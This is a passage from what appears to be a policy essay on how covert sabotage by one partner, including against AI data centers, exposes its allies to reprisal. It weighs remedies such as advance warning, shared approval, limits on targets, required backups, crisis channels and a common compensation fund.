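Misattribution adds risks that the ally did not accept. Suppose another partner runs five operations of its own, and the rival blames the ally for half of the ones it exposes. Each of the partner's operations adds 6 to the ally's expected loss, or 30 in all, which brings the total to 90 when the ally's own five operations are included. An ally that had refused to sabotage anything would still face the 30, and could not reduce it by being more careful. If the rival blamed the whole alliance for every operation it exposed, the 30 would become 60.

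Failing to inform the ally matters in two ways. If its partner mentions only one of five joint operations, the ally thinks it has accepted a cost of 12 when the real figure is 60. It also loses the chance to prepare. Suppose that with some warning it could copy important data abroad and move staff out of danger, which would reduce the cost of a reprisal from 100 to 60. Telling more people might raise the chance of exposure from 40 to 50 percent. The expected cost of one operation would then be

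0.5 × 0.3 × 60 = 9

This is still lower than 12, so the ally should want the warning even though a warning makes exposure more likely. On these numbers, it would be better off with a warning as long as the chance of exposure stayed below about 67 percent. The partner running the operation might accept every number and still object to sharing the plan, because a leak before the attack could ruin months of work.

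### Rules between partners

Warning allies in advance is the obvious remedy, but the 2021 dispute over Natanz shows how easily an unwritten promise to do so can fail. A useful agreement would have to settle how much warning is enough and which operations it covers, and name someone able to assess the warning. When Negele and colleagues studied Europe's preparations in 2025, the European Union's AI Office had no authority over defense or national security, which are left to the member states. Germany, the largest of them, had no equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. A minister who learns of an operation from a partner but has no experts to consult can do little with the information.

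The companies that own the data centers would have to move data or call in extra staff, but telling them would spread the secret beyond governments. A sudden rush to make backups might also alert the rival. It would be safer to require important customers to keep a copy of their data in another region at all times. The Gulf strikes showed how much this helps, and it reveals nothing about any operation. Such a requirement would be harder to impose in countries that insist on keeping sensitive data at home.

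**Shared approval** would go further by letting an ally refuse. It addresses entrapment most directly, since a government can hardly say that its partner dragged it into an operation it approved. But it also does the most damage to secrecy, because more ministers and officials have to know the details, and for longer. If the operation comes to light, every government that approved it is an accomplice. A veto might also fail to stop a determined partner, which could leave its allies out the next time.

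Partners could limit these drawbacks by requiring approval only from governments whose territory, people or computer systems an operation would use. That would have given the Dutch cabinet a say over Stuxnet, if its intelligence service had passed the request on. This rule would not help a country like Bahrain if it was exposed only because it hosted American companies.

**Limits on targets** require less disclosure, because partners can agree on them before anyone plans an operation. The partners might rule out hospitals, the software that controls shared clouds, widely used programs and models that the developer intends to publish. They could also require malicious code to stay within one network, as fast16 did, and to stop spreading on a fixed date, as an early version of Stuxnet did. If the rules leaked, they would reveal that the partners were thinking about sabotage, but not where or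 when it would happen.

Allies would have trouble checking that anyone obeyed these limits. Saboteurs would also have a reason to break them because, under Maschmeyer's trade-off, tighter control makes an operation slower or weaker. A change in 2010 made Stuxnet better at spreading, and American officials could not say afterward who had agreed to it. Limits would be more believable if each partner let another inspect its code, but that would bring back the problem of telling people about the operation.

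The last remedy is for partners to agree in advance on what to do if the sabotage is exposed. They could decide who warns the others, whether they will all deny responsibility, and who will help a country that suffers a reprisal. Chatham House recommends cross-border response teams and suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private channels between governments during an AI-related cyber crisis. Its proposals concern cyberattacks in general, but the same arrangements could help an innocent ally explain to China that it was not involved. The explanation might not convince Beijing, as Clinton's denial probably did not convince Tehran, but the ally could at least offer it before China chose a target.

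A government can't easily compensate an ally for damage from a reprisal if paying amounts to confessing to the sabotage. Allies could avoid this problem with a common fund that covered any attack on a data center, whatever the reason. A government could then help the victim without admitting that it had caused the reprisal. The fund might also make partners more willing to take risks, because others would share the cost. Snyder found the same problem with firm support for an ally. To discourage this, allies could make a government that started an operation without telling anyone pay a larger share.

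To apply that penalty, the partners would have to establish who had started the operation, so somebody would have to reveal a secret. General rules about targets, backups and compensation reveal much less than notice of a particular attack, so they would be easier to agree on first. But an ally still would not know how many operations its partner was running.
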